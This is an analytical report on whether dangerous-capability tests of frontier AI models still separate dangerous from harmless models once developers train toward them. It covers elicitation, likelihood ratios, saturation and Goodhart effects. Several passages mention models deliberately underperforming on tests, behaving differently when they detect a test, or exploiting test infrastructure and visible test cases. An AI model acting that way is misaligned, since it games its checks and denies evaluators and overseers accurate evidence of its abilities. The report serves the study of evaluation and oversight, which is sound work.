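# Whether dangerous-capability tests still warn of danger once AI developers optimize against them

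## What dangerous-capability tests are and what developers use them for

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model has abilities that could enable severe harm. Developers mainly test for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run such tests on new models, usually before release, and outside evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute run others. A dangerous-capability suite is a set of these tests that developers use to help make decisions about safeguards and release.

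Alignment tests, which are separate from dangerous-capability tests, check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames dangerous capability as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. A model that obeys every instruction is still dangerous if it can guide a criminal through an attack. The primer counts an ability as dangerous only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment adds little for someone who has no centrifuges.

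Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model. A high score is an early warning that the model may need stronger protections. A low score supports a rule-out, the inference that the model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails tasks that the capability would require. But training on coding and science problems that resemble the tests, which developers do because customers pay for those skills, raises scores towards the top of the scale. Other kinds of training lower scores but may leave the ability in place. As a result, it is uncertain what a high score still warns of and whether a low score still shows that a danger is absent.

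### Origins

Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers should test models both for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them, and should let the results shape decisions about training and release. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) and reasoning about themselves. They found early signs of dangerous capabilities but no strong ones.

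Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, paired capability levels with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such documents are now known as safety frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. GovAI lists AI laws in California, New York and the European Union among those that build on these frameworks.

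### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework connects a feared event to a measurement, and the measurement to an action the developer must take. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps up to the measurement from the standpoint of people who build hacking tests. The evaluator starts with the decision to be made, such as whether to release a model. They then develop a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how, and narrow it to concrete scenarios. From these they work out which capability would make the critical difference to the attacker. Finally, they set a capability threshold, the level at which that capability becomes dangerous and stronger safeguards become necessary.

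In their running example, the attacker is a software developer who attacks the critical facility where they work. This person can already program and knows the site, so a test of programming or outside reconnaissance would reveal little about the danger. The test should instead measure the skill the insider lacks, which is moving between machines inside the network without setting off alarms.

The same reasoning applies to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, where the damage could be catastrophic. On this threat model, the novice mostly lacks expertise, so evaluators test whether an AI model can supply it, for example by answering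 hard questions from laboratory virology. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, bounties for outsiders who get around the classifiers, and security controls against model theft.

Developers have often applied safeguards without proof that a model had reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's novice threshold, called High, covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser and other software for the user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help, but activated the High safeguards as a precaution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing before release could not rule out meaningful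 help to novices.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment at every step. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that frameworks describe the amount of help that matters with words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which have no agreed definition. It also says it is unclear which combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has reached a threshold. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during test design, because disputes do far more harm once the results are in.

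### Ability and safeguards need separate tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether the protections around the model stop a user from getting its help. The two are easy to confuse because evaluators can run both on the same tasks.

SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before the model's release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an AI agent can get a dangerous sequence past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. A variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the configurations with full production safeguards refused every request. The refusals were evidence only about the safeguards, and reading them as a capability result would have wrongly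 suggested that the model was harmless.

SecureBio then tested each layer separately. With the external classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The model's own training to refuse had evidently stopped working on this task, and the failure hadn't been visible with the classifiers on. This mattered because attackers can trick classifiers and developers turn them off for trusted customers. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests.

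Developers also use separate methods to test safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways around the company's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system's results with the findings of outside bounty hunters between April and September 2026. A successful bypass reveals a weakness in the classifiers but very little about how much biology the model knows.

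### The main formats

Question sets are the cheapest format. The model answers multiple-choice or short open questions, and the evaluator compares its score with that of human experts. SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Such tests are easy to repeat across models, but they measure knowledge, and building a weapon also takes materials and practical skill.

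Agent tasks require the model to act, usually with software tools and over many steps. The standard example in hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the attacker has to complete a long series of linked steps in a simulated network. Agent tasks are starting to appear in biology too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Agent tasks resemble the real threat more closely than questions do, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that capture-the-flag puzzles include an explicit goal that a real attacker would have to work out, and that ranges may contain no defenders.

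In expert red teaming, specialists question the model freely and follow up on whatever looks worrying. SecureBio's virologists did this with GPT-6.2 Astra alongside the automated tests. Experts can notice an ability that nobody wrote a test for, but their findings are harder to compare across models.

Trials with human participants measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they have. The evaluator gives one group the model and another group only the internet, for example. CSIS reports two such studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 54%. In the other, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed it.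 Completing laboratory work is closer to the threat than writing a protocol, but the second study tested only mid-2025 models, and newer ones have come out since.

### How an evaluator gets a model's best performance

How reliably a test can rule out a dangerous capability depends on how hard evaluators try to bring it out, because a model can fail a task that it could have done with better help. This help is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, tools, attempts and training that bring out a model's best performance. For instance, OpenAI ran the capability tests for its August update of GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, but ran other safety tests at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way. Elicitation is sometimes inadequate. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, reports that some tests in the policy's first year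 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated capabilities to be small.

Refusals can also lower a model's score, so evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The "railfree" variant that SecureBio received served this purpose because it had no biological safeguards.

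A further choice is how many attempts to allow. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a given task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten. OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of its capture-the-flag challenges in 2024, and the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. The right *k* depends on the threat. A hacker may be able to retry at almost no cost, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up weeks and materials.

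### When a score stops being informative

A test is contaminated when its questions, its solutions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to find a flaw in code after being trained on the solution. The model can write the attack from memory, so the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could discover a new flaw. Keeping the task out of the training data does not fully solve the problem, because a model with internet access may look the flaw up. Removing internet access prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack.

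A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum, or so far above the set threshold, that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out a dangerous capability. If every new model solves all the hacking puzzles in a set, evaluators can't use the set to tell which model is the better hacker. A test can stop being useful for ruling out a capability well before models reach the maximum score. If an evaluator had set the threshold on the virology test at the experts' score of 21.6%, the test could not rule out the capability in a model that scored 61%, even though that model still gets more than a third of the questions wrong.

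### The frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two capability levels in each area. High capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

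OpenAI's Astra model shows how test results move a model between the levels. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has separate groups of biology tests for High and Critical. For cybersecurity, it lists threshold tests only for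 Critical, presumably because a model already found to meet that threshold doesn't need to be tested for High. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

Anthropic gives individual tests a smaller formal role. In the July 2026 version of its policy, the company writes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it uses test results and other evidence to argue how much risk remains after safeguards. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's argument about misaligned models includes eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This approach can still work if a test stops working, but it gives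 outsiders less to check. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had passed its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

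Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of January 2026 a model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This threshold describes consequences in the world, which no test measures directly. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's weapons threshold aren't test scores either, so someone at each of the three companies has to argue from test scores to whether a model has reached the threshold.

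## How a test score supports a warning or an all-clear

A low score supports an all-clear if any model that could do the harm could also do the test task. A model that fails the task then can't do the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI systems, calls this an inability argument. Its conclusion is that the model is too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

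A high score doesn't support a warning in the same way that a low score supports an all-clear. Severe harm usually takes more than the tested skill, so a model may do the task and still be unable to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that some of the company's evaluations help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't mean it has.

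### What a rule-out assumes

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how test scores can be used to rule out a hacking threat. In the example, a person with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The danger is that the model raises this person to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. The evaluator chooses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and sets the pass mark at what an apprentice would score. If the model scores below the mark on both sets, the developer concludes that it can't raise the person to that level.

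In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions behind an all-clear. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to the harm, the tested skill must be necessary for that harm, and the elicitation must be adequate. *Safety Cases* adds that the model must stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.

Evaluators can easily misjudge whether a model needs the tested ability to cause harm. For example, a model that can't write an attack program from scratch might still help an attacker adapt a published one, so failing a test of the first ability is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

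An all-clear is more reliable when the model has failed an easier test. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least sophisticated attacks that could cause harm, because a model that can't support those is unlikely to support harder ones. But as a task gets easier, a larger share of harmless models can do it. A model that fails an undergraduate microbiology exam is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so failing the exam supports an all-clear. Passing it would be very weak evidence of danger, because any decent biology tutor can pass. To support a warning, a test has to measure a skill that few harmless models have.

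No evaluator can be certain of all these assumptions, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim in the argument. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of three assumptions (threat coverage, necessity and elicitation) should be only 73% sure that all three hold, if the doubts are independent.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a score should change an evaluator's mind. It is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 4:

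odds of danger after the score = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(score | dangerous model) / P(score | harmless model)

The vertical bar means "given". Here, a model is dangerous if it has the capability being tested and harmless if it doesn't. If dangerous models get a certain score three times as often as harmless ones, that score triples the odds that the model is dangerous. If both get it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds.

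In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to attempts to draw harmful output from a model. Even if an attack works on 90% of unsafe models, its failure in a given test is no evidence of whether the model is safe if the attack also works on 90% of safe models.

A test can provide good evidence for an all-clear but only mediocre evidence for a warning. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Dangerous models score high 95% of the time and harmless models 30% of the time. A high score multiplies the odds of danger by 95/30, or about 3.2, and raises the chance of danger to 44%. A low score multiplies the odds by 5/70, or 1/14, and cuts the chance to 1.8%.

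If training raises the harmless models' scores so that 95% of them also score high, both ratios become 1, and the chance of danger stays at 20% whatever the score. If developers instead push scores down until only 40% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones score high, a low score multiplies the odds of danger by 60/90, which leaves the chance at 14%. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous.

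| | Dangerous models scoring high | Harmless models scoring high | Chance of danger after a high score | Dangerous models scoring low | Harmless models scoring low | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 190 | 240 | 44% | 10 | 560 | 1.8% |
| Training lifts harmless models | 190 | 760 | 20% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Developers push scores down | 80 | 80 | 50% | 120 | 720 | 14% |

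The starting chance of danger matters as much as the test. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, includes the calculation for rare events. When 1% of cases are truly violent, a tool must flag violent cases at 99 times the rate of nonviolent ones for half of its flags to be right. With the original test above and a starting chance of 1%, a high score would raise the chance of danger only to about 3%. A high starting chance weakens an all-clear instead. If models in general become so capable that the starting chance is 80%, a low score on the same test leaves a 22% chance of danger, even if nobody has tampered with the test or trained toward it.

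### False alarms and missed dangers

Pressure that raises scores mainly causes false alarms. Training on similar tasks can teach harmless models the tested skill without whatever else the harm requires. In the example, this increases the number of harmless models that trigger a warning from 240 to 760, while the number of dangerous models the test misses stays at 10. When pressure lowers scores instead, the main effect is that the test misses more dangerous models, 120 rather than 10, though there are also fewer false alarms.

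OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and high recall, the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm. In the example, upward pressure cuts precision from 44% to 20% and leaves recall at 95%. Downward pressure cuts recall to 40% but raises precision to 50%, so a developer that checked only precision would think the test had improved.

A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards or delays, while a missed danger can put a dangerous model on the market without protection. Kaur derives a release rule from these harms, under which a model should be released only if the odds of danger are no higher than the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of releasing a dangerous model. After a low score on the original test, the odds are 10 to 560, so release is justified if a missed danger is up to 56 times as harmful as a delay. With scores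 pushed down, that limit falls to 6 times. If training has raised the harmless models' scores, the limit is 4 times, the same as before the test. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a missed danger 100 times as harmful as a delay, so even a low score on the original test would not be enough by itself to justify release.

False alarms can also lead people to miss real dangers later. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict may deprive developers of a model's benefits and lead people to distrust the evaluation by the time a real risk appears. An evaluator who has seen a test give warnings about many harmless models has good reason to discount the next warning, and can't tell from the test which warning is real.

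### Why a saturated test leaves the question open

When nearly every new model scores high, harmless models get high scores about as often as dangerous ones, so a high score doesn't show danger. The evaluator can no longer use the test for an all-clear either, because almost no model scores low. The right estimate of a model's danger is the one the evaluator had before the test, adjusted for any other evidence.

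A developer may wrongly treat the absence of proof as reassurance, and an outsider may wrongly treat a perfect score as proof of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company had supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic's tests for ruling out dangerous capabilities in automated AI research have stopped being useful in a similar way.

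A developer can be justified in acting once it can no longer rule out danger, even before it confirms the danger. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, including those in training and evaluation. It took these steps on preliminary results, 25 days before it concluded that Astra met the threshold. This order makes sense under the release rule above, because a developer can act before it thinks danger is likely if the possible harm is great enough.

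### Can a test establish that a model lacks an ability?

Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more. A failure may only reflect weak elicitation, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

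The main evidence comes from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. In its original setup, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator with a pass mark anywhere between 5% and 71% would have had to withdraw the all-clear, even though the model hadn't changed. The new result removed the grounds for calling GPT-4 Turbo safe, but it didn't show that the model was a dangerous hacker. In the arithmetic, poor elicitation has the same effect as pushing scores down, because both cause more of the dangerous models to score low.

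Test results can put a limited upper bound on how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur calculates that if a model produces none in 520 independent trials, the true rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model with a 0.57% rate would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 400 independent attempts, and a hacker may be able to make that many. The bound also applies only to trials like those in the test, with the same elicitation. Test tasks are often variations on a few templates, which makes the effective number of trials smaller than the number run.

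Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about AI systems that act on their own. For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could. They have advantages such as access to a helpful-only model and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that evaluators in 2024 were outdoing attackers in practice. For a misaligned model acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and such a model might score low on purpose or use a route no human has thought of.

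A decision to release a model requires low enough odds of danger, not proof of safety, so the objection is not decisive. A serious search that fails to find the capability does lower those odds. Of the figures in the worked example, evaluators know least about the 95%, the rate at which dangerous models score high. Kaur proposes estimating it with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and measuring how often the procedure brings it out. That rate will be too optimistic if the new model, unlike the reference model, behaves differently when it detects a test.

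Early warning also depends on the assumption that some milder, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart see no good grounds for this. A single improvement could produce both abilities at once, or the gap between them could be shorter than the time between tests. In either case, even a test with an excellent likelihood ratio would give its warning too late for anyone to prepare.

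### The missing step in company reports

Developers often publish scores and a conclusion without the reasoning that connects them. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it said its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three tracked areas. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI described the remaining test as approaching saturation. The company did not explain how those results supported the conclusion, or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave six multiple-choice results on weapons-related knowledge but no human scores for comparison, so a reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe despite being stronger.

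The conclusions may still have been right. Developers know things that don't appear in the scores, such as how closely a model resembles a predecessor already in wide use. But an outsider can't calculate a likelihood ratio from a score alone, and the other numbers needed are mostly missing. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

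### Tests as one input among several

Developers reply that they don't base their decisions on test scores alone. OpenAI uses both automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have reached a threshold, and "deep dives" such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies. Its advisory group then makes what the company calls a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which concedes part of Barnett and Thiergart's point. Its governance framework calls for safety margins to allow for this uncertainty.

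The reply is sound in principle, because likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so enough weak tests can add up to a strong case. With scores pushed down as in the example, an evaluator would need seven independent low scores to get the reassurance that one gave before. But the tests may not be independent. If the same training has shifted the scores on all of them, or the model recognizes all of them as tests, adding more provides little extra evidence. Kaur similarly argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

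Some conclusions rest on a comparison between models instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. This avoids translating a score into an absolute level of danger, but it requires tests that can still distinguish the two models and a separate argument that the risk from the stronger model is acceptable.

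How much the other evidence helps also depends on when developers collect it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model stays below the preset scores on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can request a deep dive for more evidence, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI would therefore probably investigate a high score caused by training toward the test, but it could release a dangerous model with suppressed scores without investigating further.

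## How training toward a test separates the score from the threat

Training can raise a model's score on a test suite, its narrow skill at tasks like those in the suite, and the wider ability that would make it dangerous. For capture-the-flag challenges, the narrow skill is solving the puzzles, and the wider ability is breaking into networks that people use and defend. Without optimization against the suite, the three usually rise together because a better model is better at most things, so the score is evidence about the threat. Optimization can raise one without the others.

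### How optimization reaches a suite

When test items leak into the training data, the score can rise without the model becoming more dangerous, because the model can answer from memory. Outsiders can rarely check for leaks, because they don't have the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of 23 published results on public tests without adequate figures on how much of the test data was also in the training data.

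Training on tasks like those in the test raises both the score and the narrow skill. Developers do this on purpose, for instance by building environments that reward a model for each software flaw it finds. The wider ability rises only as far as the practised skill carries over to the threat. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counted a model as contaminated even if it had seen only other data from the same distribution as the test. That definition puts memorized answers and learned skills in one category, although they matter very differently for safety because only a learned skill might help an attacker with a new target.

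Developers also save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and keep one that scores well. That checkpoint is probably a little more capable than the rest and also a little lucky, so choosing it raises the test score more than it raises the model's actual capability.

Developers can also use benchmarks to choose training data, which raises the narrow skill as well as the score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text through extensive trials on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated method. It measures how similar a sample of 10 million documents is to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on the results, and uses the classifier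 to rank and filter all the available text. A benchmark can shape the training data this way even if the data contains no test questions.

Tuning prompts and tools on the test suite doesn't change the model. If a prompt works because of a quirk in the suite's items, only the score rises. Better general tools bring out an ability the model already had, and an attacker with similar tools could use it too. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by trying the same prompts and tools on tasks that nobody used to tune them.

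### The four Goodhart effects

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a measure weakens its link to what it stands for. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

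The regressional effect comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. Suppose a developer tests 30 checkpoints on virology questions and sends the top scorer to outside experts. The top scorer owes part of its lead to lucky guesses, so the experts will probably find it weaker than its score suggested. In the simplest model, the score is ability plus random noise. If the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

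expected ability = score × var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. Let the variance of ability be 1. A score of 2 then implies an expected ability of 1.6 if the noise variance is 0.25, but only 0.4 if it is 4. If models become dangerous at an ability of 1, about 16% of models are dangerous to begin with. A score of 2 raises that chance to 91% on the less noisy test and to only 25% on the noisier one.

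*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest of the four effects to correct for, because Bayes' rule does so. An evaluator who knows how noisy a test is can discount its scores by the right amount.

In the extremal effect, a relationship that held among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Evaluators might find that, among models that score below human experts in virology, those with higher scores also give novices better help in the laboratory. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the experts, and a pattern among weaker models is only weak evidence of how much a model helps at that level. The benefit might level off because a novice can use only so much advice, or jump because the model is good enough to troubleshoot a failed experiment.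 *Embedded Agency* describes this effect as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behavior changes sharply outside the familiar range.

The causal effect comes from intervening on a score instead of selecting on it. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, students take two tests whose results are correlated. If a teacher coaches general test-taking skills, the results on one test will probably predict the results on the other less well. Likewise, scores on hacking puzzles may have predicted real hacking ability because both depended on general programming skill. Training on the puzzles raises the score through something other than that skill, so the score predicts hacking ability less well. Leaked answers are an extreme case, equivalent to a teacher changing the grades.

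The adversarial effect requires someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a rule requires expensive safeguards above a certain score, a developer has a reason to prefer the checkpoint that scores just below it. The model can also be the adversary, by failing on purpose or by cheating. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to game a measure deliberately. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites more recent cases from the evaluator METR in which leading models exploited the test infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the task.

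Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a misleading test score does not by itself show what made it misleading. If a model solves most hacking puzzles but fails against a real network, the cause could be luck, leaked answers, training on puzzles or cheating, and these call for different remedies. Repeating the test with fresh puzzles would reveal luck or leaked answers but not puzzle training, because a model trained on puzzles would do well on the fresh ones too.

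### Why untested skills fall behind

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a formal reason to expect a gap between tested and untested skills. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only some of those dimensions. They prove that the system puts less effort into the uncovered dimensions than it would if it optimized only for true quality.

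Suppose that two skills matter equally, only one is tested, and the system gives equal weight to the test and to true quality. The tested skill then counts twice as much as the other. If each skill grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system spends 80% of its effort on the tested skill instead of half.

The theorem concerns the share of effort a developer gives each skill, not how capable the model becomes at it. A developer with ten times as much computing power for its next model can improve the untested skill a great deal while giving it a smaller share of the effort. The theorem also assumes that practice at one skill has no effect on another, which is doubtful for language models. If a model was trained on hacking puzzles, an evaluator can therefore conclude that its puzzle score probably overstates its ability against real networks, compared with a model that had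 no such training, but not that it is harmless there.

### When further optimization turns harmful

In the regressional formula, a higher score always means a higher expected ability, however noisy the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. They too treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and they examine how closely the measure and the goal are related among the top scorers as selection becomes stricter.

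When ability and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and ability fades extremely slowly among the top scorers, so stricter selection stays useful for a long time. If ability has an upper limit and the error has a somewhat thicker, exponential tail, scores above a certain point carry no further information about ability. Selection does harm when the error follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but far from negligible, and has a thicker tail than ability. The top scorers are then less able, on average, than models with merely good scores. If the error has a sufficiently thinner tail than ability, the score remains an excellent measure even under strong selection.

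The reversal happens because large errors tend to overshoot by large amounts. A weak model needs a bigger error than a strong one to get past a high cut-off. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a required size tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that size. The weakest models past the cut-off therefore tend to have the highest scores. According to a rough rule that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive for such errors, selecting a group narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

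Test scores stop at 100%, so these limits don't apply to them literally, but leaks produce a similar pattern of errors, in which most models gain nothing and a few gain enormously. Suppose one model in 50 has memorized a test and one in 500 is able enough to get a perfect score without memorizing it. A perfect score is then ten times as likely to come from memorization as from ability, while a good but imperfect score may be quite trustworthy.

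El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results also assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, they construct a case in which optimizing the measure makes results on the goal worse without limit. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, and they call for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. They are concerned with training AI systems that may escape human control. With a capability test, evaluators can look for that point afterwards by writing new tasks and checking whether the old scores still predict performance on them.

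### Adaptive overfitting

Adaptive overfitting means inflated scores that come from repeatedly choosing models or methods by their results on the same test. If an evaluator fixes all the comparisons in advance, the role of luck is easy to limit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, give the standard bound for *k* models and a test of *n* independent items:

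P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*)

Here ε is the gap between a model's score on these items and the share of all such items it would solve. With 40 items and 100 comparisons, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives an ε of about 0.32, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that all 100 scores are within 32 percentage points of their true values. A 40-item test is imprecise even before anyone optimizes against it, since the margin for a single model is 21 points. With 1,000 items, the margin for 100 comparisons would be about 6 points.

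The bound requires that the models don't depend on the test items. That condition fails once a developer adjusts the next prompt or training run in response to a score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list common ways this happens, including tuning a model's settings on the test data and using the score to decide when to stop. They show that a bound can still hold if it allows for every sequence of results the developer might have seen.

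A 40-item test has 41 possible scores, so after 99 rounds there are 41^99 possible histories. Because there are so many, this reasoning gives the hundredth model a margin of error of more than 200 percentage points. No score can be wrong by more than 100 points, so the worst-case bound is uninformative. It passes 100 points after only about twenty rounds.

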